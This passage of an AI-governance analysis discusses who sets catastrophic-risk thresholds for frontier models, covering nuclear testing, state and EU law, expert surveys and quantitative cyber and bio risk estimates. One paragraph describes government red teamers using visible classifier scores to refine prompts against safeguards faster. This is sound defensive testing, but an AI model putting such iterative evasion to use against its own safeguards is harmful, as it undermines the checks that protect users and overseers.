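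### What secrecy costs

NNSA is a better judge of nuclear danger than any company, and it has no product to launch. But because its tests are secret, the public can't check the questions or the result, and doesn't know whether NNSA set a cut score.

Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. NNSA could probably reveal which version of a model it tested and for how long, whether it set a cut score before testing, and whether Anthropic's engineers helped get the best performance from the model. It could do so in a short statement, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for biological and chemical tests.

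A second group with clearance could also repeat the test. British weapons scientists are obvious candidates, because they have exchanged nuclear information with their American counterparts under a treaty since 1958. The public would still have to trust officials, but a mistake would go unnoticed only if both governments made it.

### An order to stop using Claude

NNSA has no commercial interest in the results, but it answers to a president who may have a quarrel with the company. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, because it wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all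 existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced what happened to the partnership. The six months ended around the end of August. On 1 September Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos 5.1, which has a section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. The omission might only reflect the company's February policy change. The order also didn't end all of Anthropic's secret work for the government. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described recent cooperation between the company and American agencies to find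 security flaws.

The partnership may therefore have ended or continued privately. Neither side has said which, so it would be unwise to assume that NNSA has tested any Claude model released since the order. Anthropic still needs a way to judge the risk, because its Frontier Compliance Framework covers nuclear and radiological threats.

### What the British and American institutes do

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), test frontier models and safeguards more openly and tell the developers what they find. Neither sets thresholds for companies or votes on whether a model has crossed one.

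Both rely on companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 to have their models tested for national security risks before release. But a company can skip the tests, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.1.

Their advice is mostly about strengthening safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company let government red teamers see the scores its classifiers gave to their prompts. An attacker would normally learn only whether a prompt got through, but the red teamers could see how close each attempt came and adjust the next one, which helped them find weaknesses faster. At critical times they were in touch with Anthropic every day.

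The institutes came closest to influencing a ruling with the chemical risk analysis that Anthropic used for Opus 4. Public documents don't show either institute proposing the wording of the threshold or a cut score. Companies promised in Seoul to seek governments' input on thresholds, but they seem to have sought more help with tests than with thresholds.

AISI regularly publishes results under its own name, including success rates and the limits of the test, as it did in December 2026 for OpenAI's Astra models. CAISI has also published some results, including joint reports with AISI in 2024 and an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. But CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 appeared in OpenAI's safety report, and when a company publishes a tester's findings, readers can't tell what it left out.

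The American government has also acted against AI models without a published threshold for doing so. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented and said the government was still struggling to define guardrails for the industry.

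Anthropic said the security problem the government had raised did not justify the restrictions. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to withdraw them, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If the government had said in advance which capabilities would lead it to intervene, both sides could have argued about whether Mythos 5 had them.

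### What security officials want

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity chief, wants governments to agree on such triggers before an emergency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

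Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent red teaming of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
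| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories, and of benchtop machines that make DNA |

These triggers are closer to harm than most company thresholds. A model would not set off any of them just by answering a dangerous question. A DNA supplier could detect the second without access to a model or a company's tests. A larger version of Active Site's laboratory trial could provide evidence for the first or third.

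The actions are less convincing as responses, because governments would need to take most of them before a trigger was met. Nobody could tell that a sequence came from an AI model unless tracing was already in place, and independent red teamers are among the people most likely to notice the first trigger. Governments would still have to decide what to do when a trigger was met. In the bird flu case, the response was clear, since sustained spread would have meant committing billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments. Panjabi's third trigger also depends on the word "substantially", which is no more exact than the companies' "significantly".

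Panjabi's main complaint is that the White House Accord on Superintelligence largely leaves companies to judge when a risk is serious enough to act on. President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the accord on 6 October. It is voluntary and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. A Senate bill to expand the screening of DNA orders had not advanced since January.

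Anthropic already has former security officials it could consult. In August 2025 it set up an eleven-member advisory council of former senators and senior defence, intelligence and energy officials (Anthropic, 2025). The council's main task is to find uses for AI in national security, and the announcement gives it no role in setting thresholds.

Nuclear and biological specialists asked for a larger role in April 2026, when the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from universities, national laboratories, governments and AI companies to Asilomar in California. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but that weapons specialists are needed to judge when it becomes a concrete danger. They also think companies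 have often stopped short of restricting models that make them money. They want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

This would give outside specialists more power than Anthropic or OpenAI gives them now. It would work better for biology than for nuclear weapons, because most biologists can discuss their evidence with the companies' engineers. The best-informed nuclear specialists could not show the other members why they were worried, so the forum would need a smaller group with clearance to examine tests like NNSA's.

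## Laws and codes: who decides how much harm is acceptable

The specialists who met at Asilomar in April 2026 wanted a say in which AI abilities need limits. They know what an attacker could do with a model, but that doesn't settle how much risk of an attack the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Lawmakers have started to answer this question. Under California's law, a frontier model poses a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. But the law doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be, so each company still sets that limit itself.

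### A question that testing can't settle

Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a certain model would add one chance in a million per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that the model would also speed up drug discovery. Virologists and engineers could estimate the risk. Whether to release the model depends on two questions that more testing wouldn't help answer: how much the drugs are worth compared with the risk, and whether it matters that the people who might die are not the people who profit.

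*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists other judgements of this kind, such as how much to value future generations and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. It also shows that the yearly probability regulators in older industries accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. The imaginary model would barely meet the most lenient of these limits and would exceed the strictest by a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may reflect what each rule covers, since a whole transport network carries more risk than one tunnel, but disagreement about engineering can hardly explain the rest.

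The Dutch nuclear limits depend on a moral choice that physicists could not make for the regulator. They allow a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 people and one in a billion for 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, but it would fall only tenfold if the regulator counted every death equally. The Dutch evidently think that 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and other countries may reasonably disagree.

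### Whether regulators should set the level

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI argue that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to set limits on risk. A company earns the revenue from a risky release while others bear most of the harm, and afterwards it has strong reasons to decide that the risk was acceptable. A limit set in advance by someone else makes this harder. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) make a similar case by comparing AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the only judges of whether their products are safe. Writing after Google reported that a Gemini model had passed an alert threshold for cyber attacks, they called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay and whether the model had crossed it. They want independent bodies to help set thresholds as well as test models.

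The usual reply is that regulators know too little and move too slowly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of state laws, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's experience gives this some support. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later. The office that will carry it out got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

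Slow rule-making matters much more for capability thresholds than for limits on acceptable harm. Anthropic used three wordings of its threshold for novel weapons in 14 months, partly because models kept meeting the old one. But the number of deaths a society will tolerate doesn't change with each new model. Britain's limit on the yearly risk of death from an industrial site dates from about 1990, and its nuclear regulator still used it in 2020.

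The objection that regulators know too little is harder to answer. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check a company's risk estimates, and might have to make their own. But they point out that companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, lack governments' intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. They would eventually have regulators set the acceptable level of risk, which companies would use to help set their capability thresholds. For now, they think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, so they want companies to keep relying mainly on capability thresholds.

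### What the laws fix

California and New York have settled less than this. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024. Wiener drew on the report of a working group that Newsom had asked for advice. Two computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, led the group.

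Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores as the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments whose text, published on the New York State Senate website, replaces the entire original. The first version covered harm to 100 or more people and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final version covers harm to "more than fifty people", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and limits the first fine to $1 million.

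New York lowered its figure from 100 to 50, which matches California's. Neither state appears to have published a calculation behind the number, and it isn't clear which specialists, if any, advised New York on the change. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits.

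The figure helps determine which risks a company must address in its safety framework, but it doesn't prohibit the company from taking those risks. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", a standard that doesn't specify a probability. A company could apparently comply by describing a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 60 deaths and explaining that it considers this acceptable.

Some serious harms fall outside the definition. A cyber attack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the damage comes from a single incident. The 2025 attacks in which a criminal used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations might fail both tests, however much the victims lost. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available. The law's baseline therefore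 shifts as more information becomes public, whereas OpenAI uses a fixed comparison with the tools of 2021.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies can show that they meet their duties by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign define their own "systemic risk tiers", mostly in terms of what a model can do, and have to justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU itself has not set a threshold based on the number of deaths. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. The chairs who worked on safety were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, was a vice-chair.

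| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; under the Act's original timetable, fines since August 2026 |
| Level of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | No figure |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
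| Who can act against a company | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois both start in 2027. Some coverage in November 2026, including Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), gave the impression that the RAISE Act was already in force, but only the register that large developers must join by 1 January had opened. There was still no general federal law on AI in early November.

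An outsider who thinks a company has set a threshold too high can do little about it in New York or California. Private citizens can't sue under New York's RAISE Act, according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. The state's attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported, but its main job will be to enforce duties to publish, report and register. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise action on "significant" uplift rather than a halt at a stated test score, because they can always argue that they kept the vaguer promise.

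The European Commission has more power. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger the company has missed. So European officials can at least dispute the threshold itself.

New York may get some of this expertise. Its new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028 the office will report every year and may recommend changes to the Act. A research centre at Binghamton University, which is meant to bring together more than 80 researchers, will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to a Taiwanese news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). But the public won't see companies' incident reports, because they are exempt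 from the state's public records law.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI now uses two definitions of serious harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It doesn't count serious injuries toward the 50, although the American laws do. Its Preparedness Framework still sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the legal threshold is at least 40 times lower for deaths and about 200 times lower for money.

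The capability thresholds hardly differ between the two documents. The legal framework has three tiers for each of its main risks. In biology and chemistry, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold and Tier 3 repeats Critical, and the cyber tiers are nearly as close. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from a level of harm, lowering that level so far should have changed at least one of them, most clearly the one for cyber attacks. NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage without any help from AI, so a model could probably contribute to a billion-dollar attack long before it could contribute to one 200 times as costly. OpenAI seems to have set its thresholds first and added the legal figure afterwards.

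The law did change what OpenAI has to write about. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The legal framework now covers the subject, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and gives no tiers for it. OpenAI also undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Anyone who could read those conditions would know what evidence should change the company's mind, which OpenAI's threshold decisions usually don't specify.

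Anthropic uses its own definition of catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy, with examples far beyond the legal figure of 50 deaths. It meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. A company may reasonably want to concentrate on the very worst outcomes, and the state laws allow it to. But an attack that killed 500 people, ten times the legal figure, might not count as a catastrophe under the policy that sets Anthropic's thresholds.

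### What the surveyed experts wanted

Between September and October 2024, GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy network asked specialists who should set thresholds (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 answered the question on who should decide.

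| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

Of all the statements in the survey, respondents most disliked leaving thresholds to companies alone, which is close to what California's law does. They also worried about conflicts of interest (+1.54) and wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (+1.56). They supported governments acting alone less than Koessler and colleagues might have hoped. On average, they were neutral about having governments set outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds, the option closest to Koessler and colleagues' proposal.

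Respondents wanted experts to have a larger role than the public, even on questions of value. They wanted input from academics (+1.43) more than from the people most affected (+1.04) or the public at large (+0.66). Asked how to set an acceptable level of risk, they mildly favoured using expert opinion (+0.63) and were neutral on using the risks that people accept in everyday life (−0.02). An expert's opinion on acceptable risk seems to rest on little besides the expert's own values, but some respondents pointed out that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

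The researchers also ran a public consultation on an OECD web page, which drew 45 participants. Twelve of them stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public. A group this small and self-selected can't represent public opinion. The main survey has problems too, since most of those invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI policy specialists, who may like panels more than most people do. The researchers also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they didn't establish how a panel would reach a decision if its members disagreed.

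### Grading companies on the risk they accept

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 safety frameworks from AI companies against 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The criteria covered whether each company defines a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta scored highest on this, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13.

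Several companies described the outcomes they want to avoid. Meta listed them for each area of risk, and xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as New York's original bill. None of the 12 companies gave a probability along with the severity or documented how it chose its level of risk. In Seoul they had promised to set thresholds with input from trusted actors, but nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about the level of risk. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning relevant research and industry forums.

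Stelling and colleagues graded whether companies had written down a commitment, not how good it was, so a company that announced it would accept a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths would do well on this criterion. They also graded an older version of Anthropic's policy, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. None of this affects the most important finding here, that the companies' documents contain no probability, which anyone can check by reading them. OpenAI's legal framework, published later, doesn't contain one either.

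In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the New York City Council. According to 張, none could say clearly how likely their systems were to cause a catastrophe, and none would commit to automatically blocking any model that had not passed independent safety tests.

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes a federal law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and automated research. At least one independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk.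 To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Anthropic recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk for the law, although its own policy uses a different one. It also wanted the law to cover cyber attacks, for which its policy has no threshold. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the industry instead of the public.

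The June proposals are a poor fit for the familiar form of regulatory capture, in which large companies support rules that only they can afford to follow. Small developers would be exempt, and fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its strongest proposals, and said that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

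The charge is stronger when it comes to who would judge the risk. Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the responsible agency, and under one of them the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's danger. It could step in if a company skipped a required report or used an unqualified evaluator, or if the company or the evaluator found a "significant risk" of catastrophe. The company and the evaluator, neither of which answers to voters, would then decide what counts as significant. Anthropic's reason is that an agency with wide discretion could abuse it. The president's order in February against Anthropic's products gave the company grounds for that worry.

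Congress could keep that judgement for itself and limit the agency's discretion by writing an acceptable probability into the law. American aviation regulators set such a limit decades ago, at one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely. An aircraft maker can support such a figure with long records of how often parts fail. For an AI model, someone would first have to find a credible way to estimate the probability.

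## Deriving thresholds from expert estimates and risk models

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. Analysts can calculate this yearly figure with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. If lawmakers or a company have decided how much added harm is acceptable, analysts can work backwards from that limit to a capability threshold.

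Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to forge banknotes, 2 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs shops $50,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1 million a year. If a new AI model leads another 500 people to try and doubles everyone's chance of success to 4 per cent, the expected harm rises to 1,500 × 0.04 × $50,000 = $3 million a year, so the model adds $2 million a year.

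If the central bank accepts only $1 million of added harm, the total must stay at or below $2 million. With 1,500 forgers, that allows a success rate of about 2.7 per cent, because 1,500 × 0.027 × $50,000 is roughly $2 million. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to raise forgers' success rate from 2 to 2.7 per cent. Printers and engineers still have to work out which test score indicates that ability. The company could also release a stronger model and restrict who uses it. If the restrictions halved the added harm, the 4 per cent model would just meet the limit.

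SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' frameworks, has done much of the work on applying this method to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers make a prediction easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the damage barely changes, they were clearly wrong, but a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to refute.

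### An estimate of $68 billion a year

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to look for a cyber threshold that all the companies could share. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage. They compared this with $1 billion, the financial figure in California's SB 53.

Anterola and colleagues started from another group's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That group had scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and looked at spending on defence. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success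 rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion. They then assumed that the model would lead to 20 per cent more attempts and that 12 per cent of these extra attempts would succeed. The added harm from phishing is therefore 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

| Attackers | Typical attacks | Harm without the model | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common criminals | Phishing, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
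| Skilled criminal groups | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite groups and states | Attacks through unknown flaws, suppliers or infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |

These figures include only the help AI gives to attackers. Defenders can use the same models to filter phishing messages and fix flaws, and Anterola and colleagues think defenders are furthest ahead against common crime. They therefore tested the effect of AI defences preventing part of the added harm from common crime. Every figure is proportional to the $500 billion starting point, so the test can be combined with the uncertainty in that number. The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

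| Added common crime that defences prevent | Starting from $100 billion | Starting from $500 billion | Starting from $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| A quarter | 11.1 | 55.5 | 111.0 |
| Half | 8.6 | 43.1 | 86.2 |
| Three quarters | 6.1 | 30.7 | 61.3 |
| All | 3.7 | 18.3 | 36.5 |

Anterola and colleagues are confident in their conclusion about public access because every result is above $1 billion. But the table varies only two of the inputs, and the researchers make clear that most of the others are guesses. They guessed how the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds of attack, how many extra attempts a model would cause, and how often most of those attempts would succeed.

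They used a success rate of 60 per cent for skilled criminal groups because Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network, which had no defenders, in six of ten runs. When they instead multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack, mostly taken from a ransomware study, they got 8.4 per cent. They describe the sevenfold gap as an open question. The lower rate would cut the skilled groups' contribution from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Combined with the lowest starting figure and complete success against common crime, it would bring the total down to about $0.55 billion, below the reference. That combination is unlikely, but it makes the conclusion slightly less secure than the table suggests.

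Other choices make the estimate too low. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, as if criminals who were already active would not use the model. If all common criminals and skilled groups used it and reached the higher rates, the total would be about $164 billion.

The $1 billion reference figure is also a poor match for the estimate. In California law it describes the damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up millions of small crimes over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough guide. As a yearly limit it would be extremely strict, since $1 billion is 0.2 per cent of the assumed cost of cybercrime, and translation software may well add more than that by helping foreign fraudsters.

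Anterola and colleagues' estimate also doesn't lead to the threshold they propose. Under their lowest threshold, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could take over AISI's network at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed allowance of text. But by their own figures, a model that never took over the network would still add about $49.9 billion a year, nearly 50 times the $1 billion reference limit. A threshold derived from that limit would therefore have to be far lower. They say their proposal doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They justify it on the grounds that the first completions were a clear change in ability, since no model had completed the network before 2026.

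Anterola and colleagues' threshold is still much easier to check than "reasonably hardened targets", though its statistical rule needs work. To keep a ruling from depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success always meets this condition. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would cross the threshold in about 40 per cent of tests with ten runs and 92 per cent of tests with 50. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs, which they would have testers set in advance.

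The calculation may be most useful for what it implies about access. A company would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would cause to get it below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues estimate that ordinary filters would leave $39.3 billion, while limiting the model to vetted users would leave $0.32 billion. They guessed how well vetting works, and the harm would exceed $1 billion if vetting let through a little over three times as much as they assumed. An auditor could test their guess by trying to get past a company's identity checks. Without such audits, a company that wanted to release a model would be largely free to choose convenient numbers. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

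### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided not to give a number. Researchers can compare their assumptions about cyber attacks with crime reports, surveys and insurance claims, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. Researchers would have to multiply guesses for all three, with no later data to correct the result. Such estimates can span a wide range. In Anthropic's August 2026 estimates for novel weapons, the highest risk per attacker is 400 times the lowest.

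A good test of the models could make up for some of the missing history, but Anterola and colleagues found none that covers the whole process, can still distinguish between the best models and has been validated by several groups. Most tests cover only part of the process, which can be misleading. Suppose forging a banknote takes three stages, whose chances of success are 80, 50 and 5 per cent. The chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2 per cent. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 2.5 per cent, even though it would get full marks on a test of that stage. A model that raised the chance of completing the last stage to 20 per cent would raise the overall chance to 8 per cent.

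Anterola and colleagues would therefore base a biological threshold on how much a model helps with the stages that hold attackers back. Nobody has published estimates of this that are detailed enough and accepted by several companies. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI responsible for the risk models. The group does not have results yet, so Anterola and colleagues describe only what a threshold would need.

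### How experts arrive at a number

When there are no records to count, analysts can ask specialists for numerical estimates. RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s, and the nuclear industry has long used similar ones. SaferAI uses a four-step variant.

1. Each expert makes a private estimate, so that nobody is swayed by a senior colleague. To reduce overconfidence, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range.
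2. The experts compare their answers and discuss them. They don't have to agree. The aim is to share evidence and to find out whether they understood the question in the same way.
3. Each expert revises the first estimate, again individually.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, the Delphi method is usually more accurate than a simple average or an unstructured discussion for near-term forecasts and known quantities. Experts do worse on unprecedented events, which include most of the harms that AI companies worry about.

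A pilot study shows how the method can connect a test score to a risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company and now needed working malicious software. Professional forecasters put the group's chance of managing this step without AI at 25 per cent. The experts looked at five hacking challenges of increasing difficulty from Cybench. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI model could solve.

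The experts' average estimate of the chance of success at this step was 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. Models have since reached that level, so by these estimates AI would now make success 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely. But only seven people gave a full set of estimates, in a two-hour online workshop that allowed 15 minutes for each challenge. They disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

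*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) was a larger study that modeled nine kinds of attack. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. In seven of the nine models, AI systems available at the time increased the total risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement grew as the imagined AI system became more capable, so their estimates were least reliable for the very capable systems that thresholds are meant to catch.

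Eliciting estimates from experts is slow, so the researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The models' probabilities were similar to those of the human experts, but the models usually predicted smaller increases in quantities and were more confident. One human expert checked all their estimates for implausible values. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that others could identify exactly where they disagree.

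Expert review can catch errors. In the companion paper on methods, Murray and colleagues describe asking one security expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data. A biologist reviewing estimates of attacks that have never happened would have less to check them against.

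Organisers can test experts on questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and then give more weight to those who did well. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the formal version of this idea to work by Cooke in 1991. Suppose two specialists answer ten such questions, each time giving a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the truth. The first specialist's range contains it nine times and the second's only four times, so the organisers give the first specialist three times as much weight as the second. If the first then estimates a risk at 10 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, the combined estimate is 20 per cent instead of the 30 per cent that a simple average would give. Organisers also have to reward narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by always answering "between 0 and 100 per cent".

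### What biosecurity experts expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute used structured forecasts to estimate how an AI's test result would change biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Expected deaths would rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

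Most respondents thought that AI wouldn't reach that result until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare OpenAI's o3 with teams of virologists, and found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most respondents had expected. The generalist forecasters made the same mistake, so a lack of training in machine learning can't fully explain it, but the experts' knowledge of virology clearly didn't help them foresee how soon AI would catch up.

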